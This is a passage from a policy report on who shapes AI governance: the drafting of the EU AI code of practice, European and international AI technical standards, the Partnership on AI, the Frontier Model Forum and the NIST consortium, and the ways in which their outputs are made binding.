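Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest recalls the organisers saying that only minor changes were still possible. The Commission's timetable, meanwhile, shows a fourth round of developers' workshops in March 2025. Many campaign groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process.

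The groups did not hear from the Commission or the AI Office before publishing on 30 April 2025. The Commission's defence, on its process page, is that developers would have to apply the code and that they attended the workshops in addition to the ordinary meetings. It also promises transparency about the workshops there, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received the minutes. The chairs did not respond specifically to the report. In the third draft, they wrote that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible" and that feedback had led to substantial changes.

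Google made the opposite complaint in a January 2025 meeting with the Commission, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers in the plenary, but developers could attend both kinds of meeting, while campaign groups could attend only one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society at all.

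The evidence for unequal access is strong, since the Commission's own pages confirm the separate workshops, but the evidence that this access changed the text is weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory could match demands to drafts, but nobody outside has published a record of what the chairs heard in the workshops. Companies also sent papers to national governments, and the American government pressed the Commission directly, so developers might have won the same changes without the workshops. Developers had the same access on external testing but did not get what they wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory's report also came out more than two months before the final text, so it doesn't cover the deletion of the rule on third-party data or rights holders' gains.

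Less is known about those last months, between March and July, when the Commission published no further draft. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, report that it held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and showed the latest version only to them. Their article, which argues for a strong code, gives no source for either claim, though Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director. If they are right, the companies had their greatest advantage when the other participants could no longer comment on the wording.

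A related complaint concerned the consultants who helped the AI Office. The consortium consisted of Wavestone, which had won a Microsoft partner award; Intellera, which belonged to Accenture, a company that works with several model developers; and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank whose paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Insiders said that the consultants collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments, which would have let them leave out an awkward point unnoticed. Corporate Europe Observatory does not report any case of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom it consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European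 Ombudsman, who examines complaints against EU institutions.

### Who signed

Developers had further influence because they could refuse to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some EU officials judged the code's success by whether big technology companies signed it, which gave those companies a reason to hold out. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without those companies, and that officials therefore wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign".

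Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. In a confidential paper it had called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google also cast doubt on its participation, but signed. The Commission named 26 signatories in its first list, published on 1 August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

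The list has since become shorter, mainly through changes among small firms. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) showed this position:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| **Signed the whole code** | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| **Signed only the safety and security chapter** | xAI |
| **Refused** | Meta |

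Apple, which was reportedly on the list for the developers' workshops, has not signed the code, and neither have the large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI must show by means other than the code that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements, and Meta must do the same for every Act requirement that applies to it.

Refusing to sign is therefore a weaker threat than leaving a purely voluntary scheme, because the Act applies to the company either way. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could have given the code general validity without the companies' signatures. The Commission had more bargaining power than the companies' threats suggested, unless it feared the American government's reaction more than an unsigned code.

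### How far the participants moved the Act's priorities

How much developers appear to have shaped the code depends on whether it is compared with the first draft or with the AI Act. Compared with the first draft, developers won more favourable terms on discrimination and third-party data, and some exceptions on external testing. But the Act does not mention checks on a supplier's data, so when the chairs deleted that commitment, they removed their own addition and returned developers to what the Act requires. The code is still stricter than the Act on external testing, which the Act permits as one method and the code makes the norm.

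The code's list of risks is the closest thing to priority-setting. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes both fundamental rights and public safety without ranking them. The code requires every developer of a highly capable model to examine four named risks, but lets the developer decide whether discrimination or invasion of privacy is serious enough to examine as well. A safety team with limited time will probably start with the four. The drafting process produced this ordering, which will direct money and staff inside companies.

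Nobody can say with confidence how much of the code came from the participants. The chairs' first draft already included cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation, as well as external testing. Like the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the chairs wrote the proposals, so demands they already shared had an advantage over those they did not. Campaigners who wanted compulsory testing got most of it, but the chairs might have kept it without them. The clearest case of participants changing the chairs' minds is the removal of discrimination from the compulsory list, and those participants were probably Google and Microsoft.

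Reporters Without Borders, which had wanted the code to cover deepfakes and propaganda, walked out before the process ended. Another group's representative, who stayed, told Corporate Europe Observatory that by continuing to take part "they get to rubber stamp it", but feared that the minimum standards would fall further if nobody was there to defend them.

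## Who writes the technical standards for AI?

The code of practice applies to general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the AI Act relies on technical standards written by private organisations. The Act requires, for example, that any risk left after a developer's precautions be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A standard is supposed to turn such words into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. Once the Commission has recognised a standard, companies that follow it can assume they comply with the law.

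The Commission gave this work to CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its global counterpart is SC 42, a committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC.

### From the Commission's request to a finished standard

The work begins with a formal request from the Commission. The first request, sent in May 2023, named ten subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission replaced it in 2025 to match the final AI Act. The table shows who can change what at each later step.

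| Step | Who decides | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| **Law and request** | EU legislators, then the Commission | The subjects, and what the standards must protect |
| **First draft** | Experts in a JTC 21 working group | The starting text, scope and methods |
| **Comment rounds** | The same experts, by consensus | Wording, tests and strictness |
| **Public enquiry** | National standards bodies, after comments from anyone in their countries | Details, or the whole draft if they reject it |
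| **Formal vote** | National standards bodies | Acceptance or rejection only |
| **Recognition** | The Commission | Acceptance or refusal; governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards |

A trade union that wants the request to cover another subject must therefore persuade the Commission, because the enquiry comes too late. The experts still decide a great deal, such as how much bias a system may show and when training data represents the population well enough.

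Most of this happens in the working groups, where experts speak for themselves and their employers rather than their countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) that a group often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy on the subject can submit it and frame the discussion. This resembles the drafter's advantage in Romer and Rosenthal's model, though here other experts can propose amendments if they have time.

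Time pressure has also affected the content. By December 2025 the group on risk management was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). To finish sooner, the group had set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in 2026.

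In October 2025 the standards bodies shortened the procedure, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of already active experts would complete the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If the enquiry result is positive, the national bodies skip the formal vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next edition. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. But outsiders normally cannot read a draft until the enquiry, so their comments may not affect the first edition. The Commission, by contrast, checks each requested draft before the enquiry begins.

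### The international committee

SC 42 follows a similar path. Its experts write a working draft, then a committee draft and a draft international standard, and national bodies comment and vote along the way. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

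The European and international organisations have agreed to give international standards priority where these meet European needs. JTC 21 can therefore adopt a text from SC 42 instead of writing its own, and ETUC reports that most of the 11 documents JTC 21 had published by June 2025 came from ISO and IEC. For these texts, much of the agenda was set in SC 42. At the time of Corporate Europe Observatory's research, SC 42's chair was a vice president in Huawei's research arm. Of the seven international standards on JTC 21's list that named an editor, six had one from a company, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. The sample is very small, but unlike membership figures, it shows who edited the standards.

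### Counting the members

Neither CEN nor CENELEC publishes a list of JTC 21's participants, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. The campaign group therefore compiled its own list of 143 people, mostly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 or whom others described as taking part. A few came from conference pages and similar sources.

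| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 54 | 38% |
| **Consultancies** | 24 | 17% |
| **Universities and think tanks** | 23 | 16% |
| **Civil society** | 13 | 9% |
| **Others** | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of participants. More than half of the corporate participants came from European companies, most of which sent only one person. Microsoft and IBM sent four each.

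Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every membership. It sees no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants have an obvious reason to mention it more often than civil servants do, because committee work can help them attract clients. The Commission put the committee's membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200 and none of the 57 missing people worked for a company or consultancy, the industry share would fall to 39%.

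In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry supplied most of the experts and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that clearly more civil society experts took part than in work on other safety laws, and that no official statistics existed.

JTC 21 then surveyed its own participants. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, according to this survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not define "independents", and the full results are on a members-only platform. The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. Moving the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample out of the industry group would make 62% of that sample non-corporate. Whether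 a consultant is independent depends on who pays them, and consultants do not have to declare that publicly.

In their statement to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC did not dispute the count. They described their confidentiality rules and said they had made unusual efforts to inform the public about the AI standards, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

Academic work has not settled the matter. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) states that most participation comes from large multinationals with teams of experts, but it cites a 2019 work for this. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) also reports unequal participation and influence. Robert Kilian, who runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, knows the industry well and has an interest in its rules.

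Even a complete list would show little about who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them.

### Votes and national delegations

National standards bodies hold the votes in JTC 21, and companies can also join these bodies. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) puts the corporate share of the national AI committees at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. On the British committee, two of 89 members came from civil society.

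A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national committees, so the same view may reach JTC 21 from apparently separate delegations. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. A delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed, so these employees were not free to vote as Microsoft wished, but they could influence that position beforehand and choose how forcefully to defend it.

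Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public, much as it does for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude AI developers, whose knowledge the standards need. This is a fair objection to copying all the rules, but the Commission could publish a Microsoft engineer's affiliation without excluding the engineer from the committee.

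The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports the decision of 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

### Why charities and small firms are scarce

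Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel costs, and their employers pay for their time. Joining a national body often requires a membership fee, which is trivial for Microsoft but not for a charity or a start-up. One participant from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents. The procedures and vocabulary also take years to learn, and some of the other experts had worked on standards for twenty years. Following SC 42 as well as JTC 21 would roughly double the work, and the European groups with a right to attend JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend SC 42.

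The EU has tried to correct this since 2012 by funding four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not only AI. They can take part in discussions but have no vote.

Their role in JTC 21 is more than symbolic:

- Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules).
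- ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, which ran the membership survey and produces the newsletter.
- ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in all five working groups.
- ECOS, the environmental coalition, mostly monitors the work.

Other schemes pay individuals. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one of the scheme's EU-funded fellows as a convenor for the quality management standard.

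Funding has clearly brought different people into standards-writing, some of them in influential posts, but its effect on the text is harder to establish. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning and argued for clear requirements. But JTC 21 keeps its working drafts confidential, so outsiders can't compare ANEC's requests with successive drafts, the way campaigners could with the code of practice.

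### Risk to the company or risk to people

The best-documented dispute concerned the meaning of "risk". SC 42 had produced ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage AI. The same Microsoft employee was editor for this item at both SC 42 and JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies and the United States pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's standard on quality management.

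In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a company's recruitment software unfairly rejects older applicants, the company could weigh possible lawsuits against the money the software saves under the ISO meaning. Under the Act's meaning, it has to consider the harm to the applicants, even if none of them sues.

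The same expert said nobody had challenged this definition in SC 42 until people in JTC 21 encountered it while preparing standards for a law. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line, keeping what suited the Act and departing from the rest. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act, and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. JTC 21 also proposed adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC notes that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover all of the Act's requirements.

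The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 lost, despite their numbers and their control over the original text. The experts who objected had the law on their side, because legislators had already decided whose risks counted and the Commission could refuse to recognise a standard that departed from that decision. The account of who raised the objection rests largely on one anonymous expert, but the Commission's ruling is on record.

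They have less help in deciding how much risk to people is acceptable, which the Act leaves open. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, said that standards bodies tend to prescribe processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak gave the example of a company that takes every required step to find and correct bias in its data, but whose system still discriminates. JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report on assessing effects on fundamental rights, but technical reports provide information and do not set requirements.

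### What is finished and what is late

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. As of early December 2026, EN 18286 appears to be the only completed standard written for the request. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, and it took effect on 14 October after the Commission recognised it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). JTC 21 has also finished a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

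Portail Qualité still listed the following as under development in July 2026, and no announcement of their completion seems to have followed.

| Standard | JTC 21's plan in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Risk management** | Finish the draft by mid-December 2025 |
| **Logging, transparency and human oversight** | Begin the enquiry on 23 January 2026; since split into three standards |
| **Conformity assessment** | Begin the enquiry by February 2026 |
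| **Cybersecurity** | Resolve comments by the end of January 2026 |
| **Bias; quality of datasets** | Produce working drafts by early 2026 |

The plan also included a standard on accuracy and robustness, with an enquiry from 11 February 2026. This standard is not on Portail Qualité's list of major projects.

Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were slowing JTC 21 down to keep the work in SC 42, but offered no direct evidence. Either way, the delays gave companies more time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists the late standards among its reasons, and the Act will now take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Small firms also gained time, but they have fewer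 lawyers to work out what the Act requires while the standards are missing.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules for standard-setting in general. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and make it easier for small firms to take part. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute and clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready.

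## What do voluntary bodies such as the Partnership on AI decide?

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit based in San Francisco, makes recommendations that companies can ignore without penalty. Following them brings no legal benefit, unlike following a recognised European standard. The Partnership brings together companies, universities, charities and news organisations to work out how people should develop and use AI. Technology companies formed it in September 2016. Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft paid for its early years, according to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*.

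### Money, seats and projects

The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was among the first to join the founding companies on the board. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) describes OpenAI as a non-profit. A later roster, in the Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, lists 18 directors, nine of them from companies, which by then included OpenAI. The other nine included three university academics and people from the BBC, the Ford Foundation and the Brookings Institution. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was the only civil rights campaign group among them, so an equal split between companies and non-profits does not give campaigners half the votes. In March 2026 the Partnership on AI replaced its chair, Apple's Jerremy Holland, with Jatin Aythora of the BBC.

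The Partnership on AI's board approves the research strategy and every new partner, but does not decide what a project concludes. Companies cannot tie their main contributions to particular projects. These rules make it harder for a funder to buy a conclusion, but they don't stop the board from leaving a subject out of the strategy, which Bachrach and Baratz would have called nondecision-making. In 2020, for example, the Partnership had no research or steering committee on how AI concentrates power in technology companies, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). It did have a project on sharing AI's economic gains more widely. Nothing published shows whether a director objected to studying the concentration of power or nobody proposed it.

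Companies provided 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropies provided 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Its tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), lists revenue of about $9.0 million in 2024, up from $6.5 million in 2023, when the organisation spent $1.5 million more than it received.

The annual report lists about 140 partners, including the ACLU, Article 19, UNICEF and most of the largest American AI companies. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are absent from the list, without explanation. Anthropic, which Amodei now heads, is not on the list either.

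### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership in 2019. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, the group welcomed the chance to work on policy but warned that ethical principles were only a first step towards "binding safeguards". Access Now resigned in October 2020.

Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had an ever smaller role in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. Members' views also differed so widely that the resulting documents were of little use to a group that wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other tools of mass surveillance.

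The Partnership published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Among its members, Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology, while the ACLU, Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported campaigns for bans.

Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said the Partnership decided case by case where taking a position would do the most good. As evidence of progress, she pointed to Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes, and to work on fairness and transparency that she thought had influenced companies. She declined to name the organisations that had taken part in some of this work.

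Two years was a short time, but a company can join a contest without changing a product, and nobody can verify a claim of influence on unnamed companies. The Partnership had also shown that it could take a firm position when it opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. Its silence on facial recognition may have been due to its funders' interests or to disagreement among members. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, but they did so during nationwide protests and without a recommendation from the Partnership.

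### The guidance on synthetic media

Lyons expected results over the following year or so and gave deepfakes as one example. The Partnership's later guidance on synthetic media (images, video and sound that AI has generated or altered) is therefore a reasonable test of her reply.

The Partnership raised the subject itself. It convened a first group in May 2019, according to its *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*. Drafting ran from January 2022 to January 2023, and a steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks. More than 50 organisations contributed, including start-ups, social media platforms, broadcasters and human rights groups. Policymakers had little part in the process, by design. *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* calls the Partnership "the primary arbiter" of the wording, so its role resembled that of the chairs who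 wrote the EU code of practice.

The human rights organisation WITNESS contributed to the guidance, having held workshops on deepfakes in Brazil, sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and elsewhere. *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) says that WITNESS took part from the start to bring in the dangers these communities had identified. WITNESS welcomed the guidance as one step, but stressed that it did not replace legislation and enforcement.

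The Partnership on AI asked for public comments on its draft *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022) by 9 September 2022. Comparing the draft with the final text shows what changed.

| | Draft for comment, 2022 | Final text, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Title** | Code of Conduct | Responsible Practices |
| **Disclosure by toolmakers** | "Require disclosure" where not knowing would matter | "Take steps to provide disclosure mechanisms" |
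| **Data to help detect fakes** | Commit to sharing it | Support research into what to share |
| **Toolmakers' own policies on use** | Adhere to, enforce and report on them | Publish them and "seek to enforce" them |
| **Platforms' detection and error rates** | Publish them | No recommendation |
| **Synthetic posts by users** | Act on intentionally misleading ones | Also disclose any that the platform confidently detects |

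The text became weaker on most of these points and stronger on the last. Some of the weakening had a practical reason, since researchers were still working out how to mark synthetic media in a way that lasts. That does not explain why the error rates disappeared, though platforms may have feared that publishing them would help people evade detection. The two texts do not show who asked for the changes.

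Eighteen organisations have adopted the guidance. Meta and Microsoft joined after the launch, as MediaPost's *Meta, Microsoft Join AI Media Standards Group* reports. Google is also a supporter, but Amazon, Apple and IBM, the Partnership's other early funders, are not.

Supporters agreed to attend meetings and to contribute a case study every year. The Partnership on AI does not audit them. It published the first case studies in March 2024, and its *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* introduced the last three. By then, each supporter had submitted one, and the Partnership was about to stop collecting case studies in that form.

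In these case studies, the Canadian broadcaster CBC explains why it decided against using AI to disguise a news source, OpenAI describes adding disclosure to images from its DALL-E generator, and TikTok describes new labelling rules. Each organisation wrote its own case study, and the studies cannot show what the organisations would have done without the guidance.

Outside tests give a better idea of what platforms do. In October 2025 the news site Indicator reported that it had published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos.

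| Platform | Does its owner support the guidance? | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **LinkedIn** | Yes (Microsoft) | 67% |
| **Pinterest** | No | 67% |
| **YouTube** | Yes (Google) | About 50% |
| **TikTok** | Yes | About a third |
| **Instagram** | Yes (Meta) | 14% |

Pinterest, the only platform whose owner had not adopted the guidance, did as well as the best of the others, and in the first test it did better than all of them. One platform is too few for a firm conclusion, but these results give no sign that supporters label more reliably. Every platform except Instagram improved between the two tests, but several governments were introducing labelling laws at the time, so we can't credit the guidance with the improvement. The tests also don't show how little the platforms might have labelled without it.

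Claire Leibowicz, who leads the Partnership's work on the subject, told Indicator after the first test that it showed the need for "rigorous verification". The 2022 draft would have partly met this need by having platforms publish their error rates. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) brought back the idea of reporting, but only as advice. It recommended regular compliance reports and suggested that organisations consider independent checks where the stakes are high. The charge of participation-washing fits poorly, because the Partnership openly states that it does not audit anyone.

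The Partnership may have more effect through other bodies. Its annual report highlights that it worked on the EU code of practice and that a US government report cited its study of how developers document their models. The citation shows that officials found the study useful, but not that they changed a rule because of it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum shows what AI companies work on when they are the only members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members must have the expertise and resources to develop such models or deploy them at scale, which rules out charities. Under Raymond and DeNardis's definition, it is an association of firms, not a multi-stakeholder forum.

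According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), each of its six member companies had one seat on the board. Member fees fund the Forum, which had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. At its launch, *Our purpose* said that the Forum would establish an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months to help guide its priorities. The 2024 version of *Our mission* still promised such a board. The governance section of the current version mentions only the board of member companies, and the annual report doesn't mention an advisory board either. Outside experts attend some meetings, such as those of the working group on biological risks, but they have no vote on the Forum's strategy.

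The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published between October 2023 and July 2026. Most concern biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, model security, or ways to test models and manage severe risks. They include advice on the safety frameworks that developers promised at the Seoul summit. None of the titles mentions jobs, discrimination or deepfakes.

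The Forum also makes decisions that commit money and effort. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum planned to include non-members next, beginning with other AI companies. The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep this exchange small, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what the companies shared or how they used it.

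The four founding companies and several philanthropies contributed to the Forum's AI Safety Fund, which has awarded more than $9 million in two rounds of grants. One grant paid for a test of whether AI models can help with laboratory work on viruses. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so an organisation governed by AI companies now manages money for research into the risks of their own products.

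Some members want to go further. Stan (2026) reported in September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a standards authority for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight.

### The consortium that changed its purpose

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency that develops methods of measurement. In 2023 it announced a consortium to work with its new AI Safety Institute on guidelines for measuring AI. The consortium started in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to more than 280, including companies, universities, non-profits, and state and local governments. The Frontier Model Forum was a founding member.

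In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium continued, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements.

On 29 May 2026 NIST removed "Safety" from the consortium's name as well, renaming it the NIST AI Consortium. Its aims now include encouraging AI adoption and promoting American AI products. FedScoop traces the change to a recommendation in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope.

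The government therefore decided the consortium's purpose, and members could accept it or leave. Without minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether members had asked for any of the changes. The detailed work changed less than the name suggests. One of the six new task groups deals with AI's risks, and another with flaws in language models, such as a tendency to produce false information and vulnerability to attack. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

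Members may have more influence inside these groups. One group will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST passes to private standards bodies, which gives its members the same head start as first drafters in the European committees. NIST admits technically capable organisations first come, first served, and according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, they must be able to contribute expertise, products, data or models. A company with a testing team can meet these terms more easily than a tenants' group whose members have been rejected by a landlord's software.

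### Whether civil society changes the priorities

The three bodies' published plans differ considerably.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | NIST consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | About 140 companies, universities, charities and others | Six AI companies at the end of 2025 | More than 280 organisations |
| **Who approves the strategy** | A board split equally between companies and non-profits | A board of member companies | The US government |
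| **Main subjects** | Jobs, media and human relationships, inclusion, business use, policy, AI safety | Biological and cyber threats, model security, safety frameworks | Testing, documentation, language-model flaws, chemical and biological security |

The Partnership gives much more attention to workers, discrimination and the media than the Forum does. Membership doesn't explain this difference, since five of the Forum's six members also belong to the Partnership. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft has sat on both boards.

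Civil society may have brought these subjects in, but we can't tell from the plans alone. The Forum's founders created it for the most advanced models, so its programme was likely to be narrower whoever joined. Philanthropies provide almost half of the Partnership's money and may favour work on jobs or inclusion. The companies may also prefer to discuss security among themselves and social questions in a wider group. To tell which explanation is right, we would need drafts of the Partnership's strategy and a record of who asked for each subject.

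The companies also seem to have committed to more in the Forum. In the Forum, they pay for safety research and share sensitive information under a signed agreement, while in the Partnership, supporters of the media guidance promised meetings and case studies. The companies' interests may explain this difference better than each body's membership does. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on its competitors' models too, so each gains from sharing it. But a platform that reliably labels AI images bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

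## What makes a forum's output binding?

Companies that adopted the Partnership on AI's media guidance faced few consequences if they left AI images unlabelled. Forums can rarely impose consequences for ignoring their outputs, so they depend on legislators, regulators, buyers or courts to do so.

### Ways to attach a cost

| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption into law** | Regulators and courts | The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's |
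| **Legal presumption of compliance** | A regulator that asks more of companies taking another route | The European standard on quality management, EN 18286 |
| **Public purchasing** | Government buyers | British central government accepts an FSC certificate as evidence that timber is legal and sustainable |
| **Contract** | Arbitrators and courts | The agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh |
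| **Certification with market access** | Buyers who refuse uncertified goods | Certified palm oil |
| **Publicity backed by monitoring** | Customers, journalists and investors | Indicator's tests of how platforms label AI images |

After the Rana Plaza factory collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed an agreement to inspect and repair factories. It gave both sides the right to go to arbitration. MSI Integrity found no contract of this kind in any of the initiatives it reviewed. The unions brought two cases, and in 2018 one brand settled for $2.3 million. The brands joined voluntarily, but after signing they could not treat the repairs as optional.

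A penalty also has to be likely enough to deter. Suppose following a rule costs a company €20 million, the fine for breaking it is €100 million, and inspectors catch one offender in ten. The expected fine is €10 million (0.1 × €100 million), so a company that considers only money will break the rule. If inspectors catch three in ten, the expected fine is €30 million and following the rule is cheaper. Catching twice as many offenders raises the expected fine as much as doubling the fine itself, so a rule's force depends on the inspectors' budget as well as its text.

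### Three ways to satisfy the AI Act

The EU combines several of these mechanisms. The AI Act imposes duties on companies, and the code of practice and technical standards give them recognised ways to show they have met those duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduce the Act's text, give developers of general-purpose models the same three options for showing compliance.

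| Route | What the developer must show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmonised standard** | That it follows the standard | Authorities must presume that it meets the duties the standard covers |
| **Code of practice** | That it keeps the code's commitments | It may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published |
| **Its own method** | "Alternative adequate means of compliance" | No presumption; the Commission assesses the method |

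A harmonised standard has a stronger effect than the code. If a company follows a standard, an authority that still suspects a breach has to make the case against the company. A company that follows the code has a good argument that it complies, but no formal presumption of compliance. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet, so their developers choose between the code and a method of their own.

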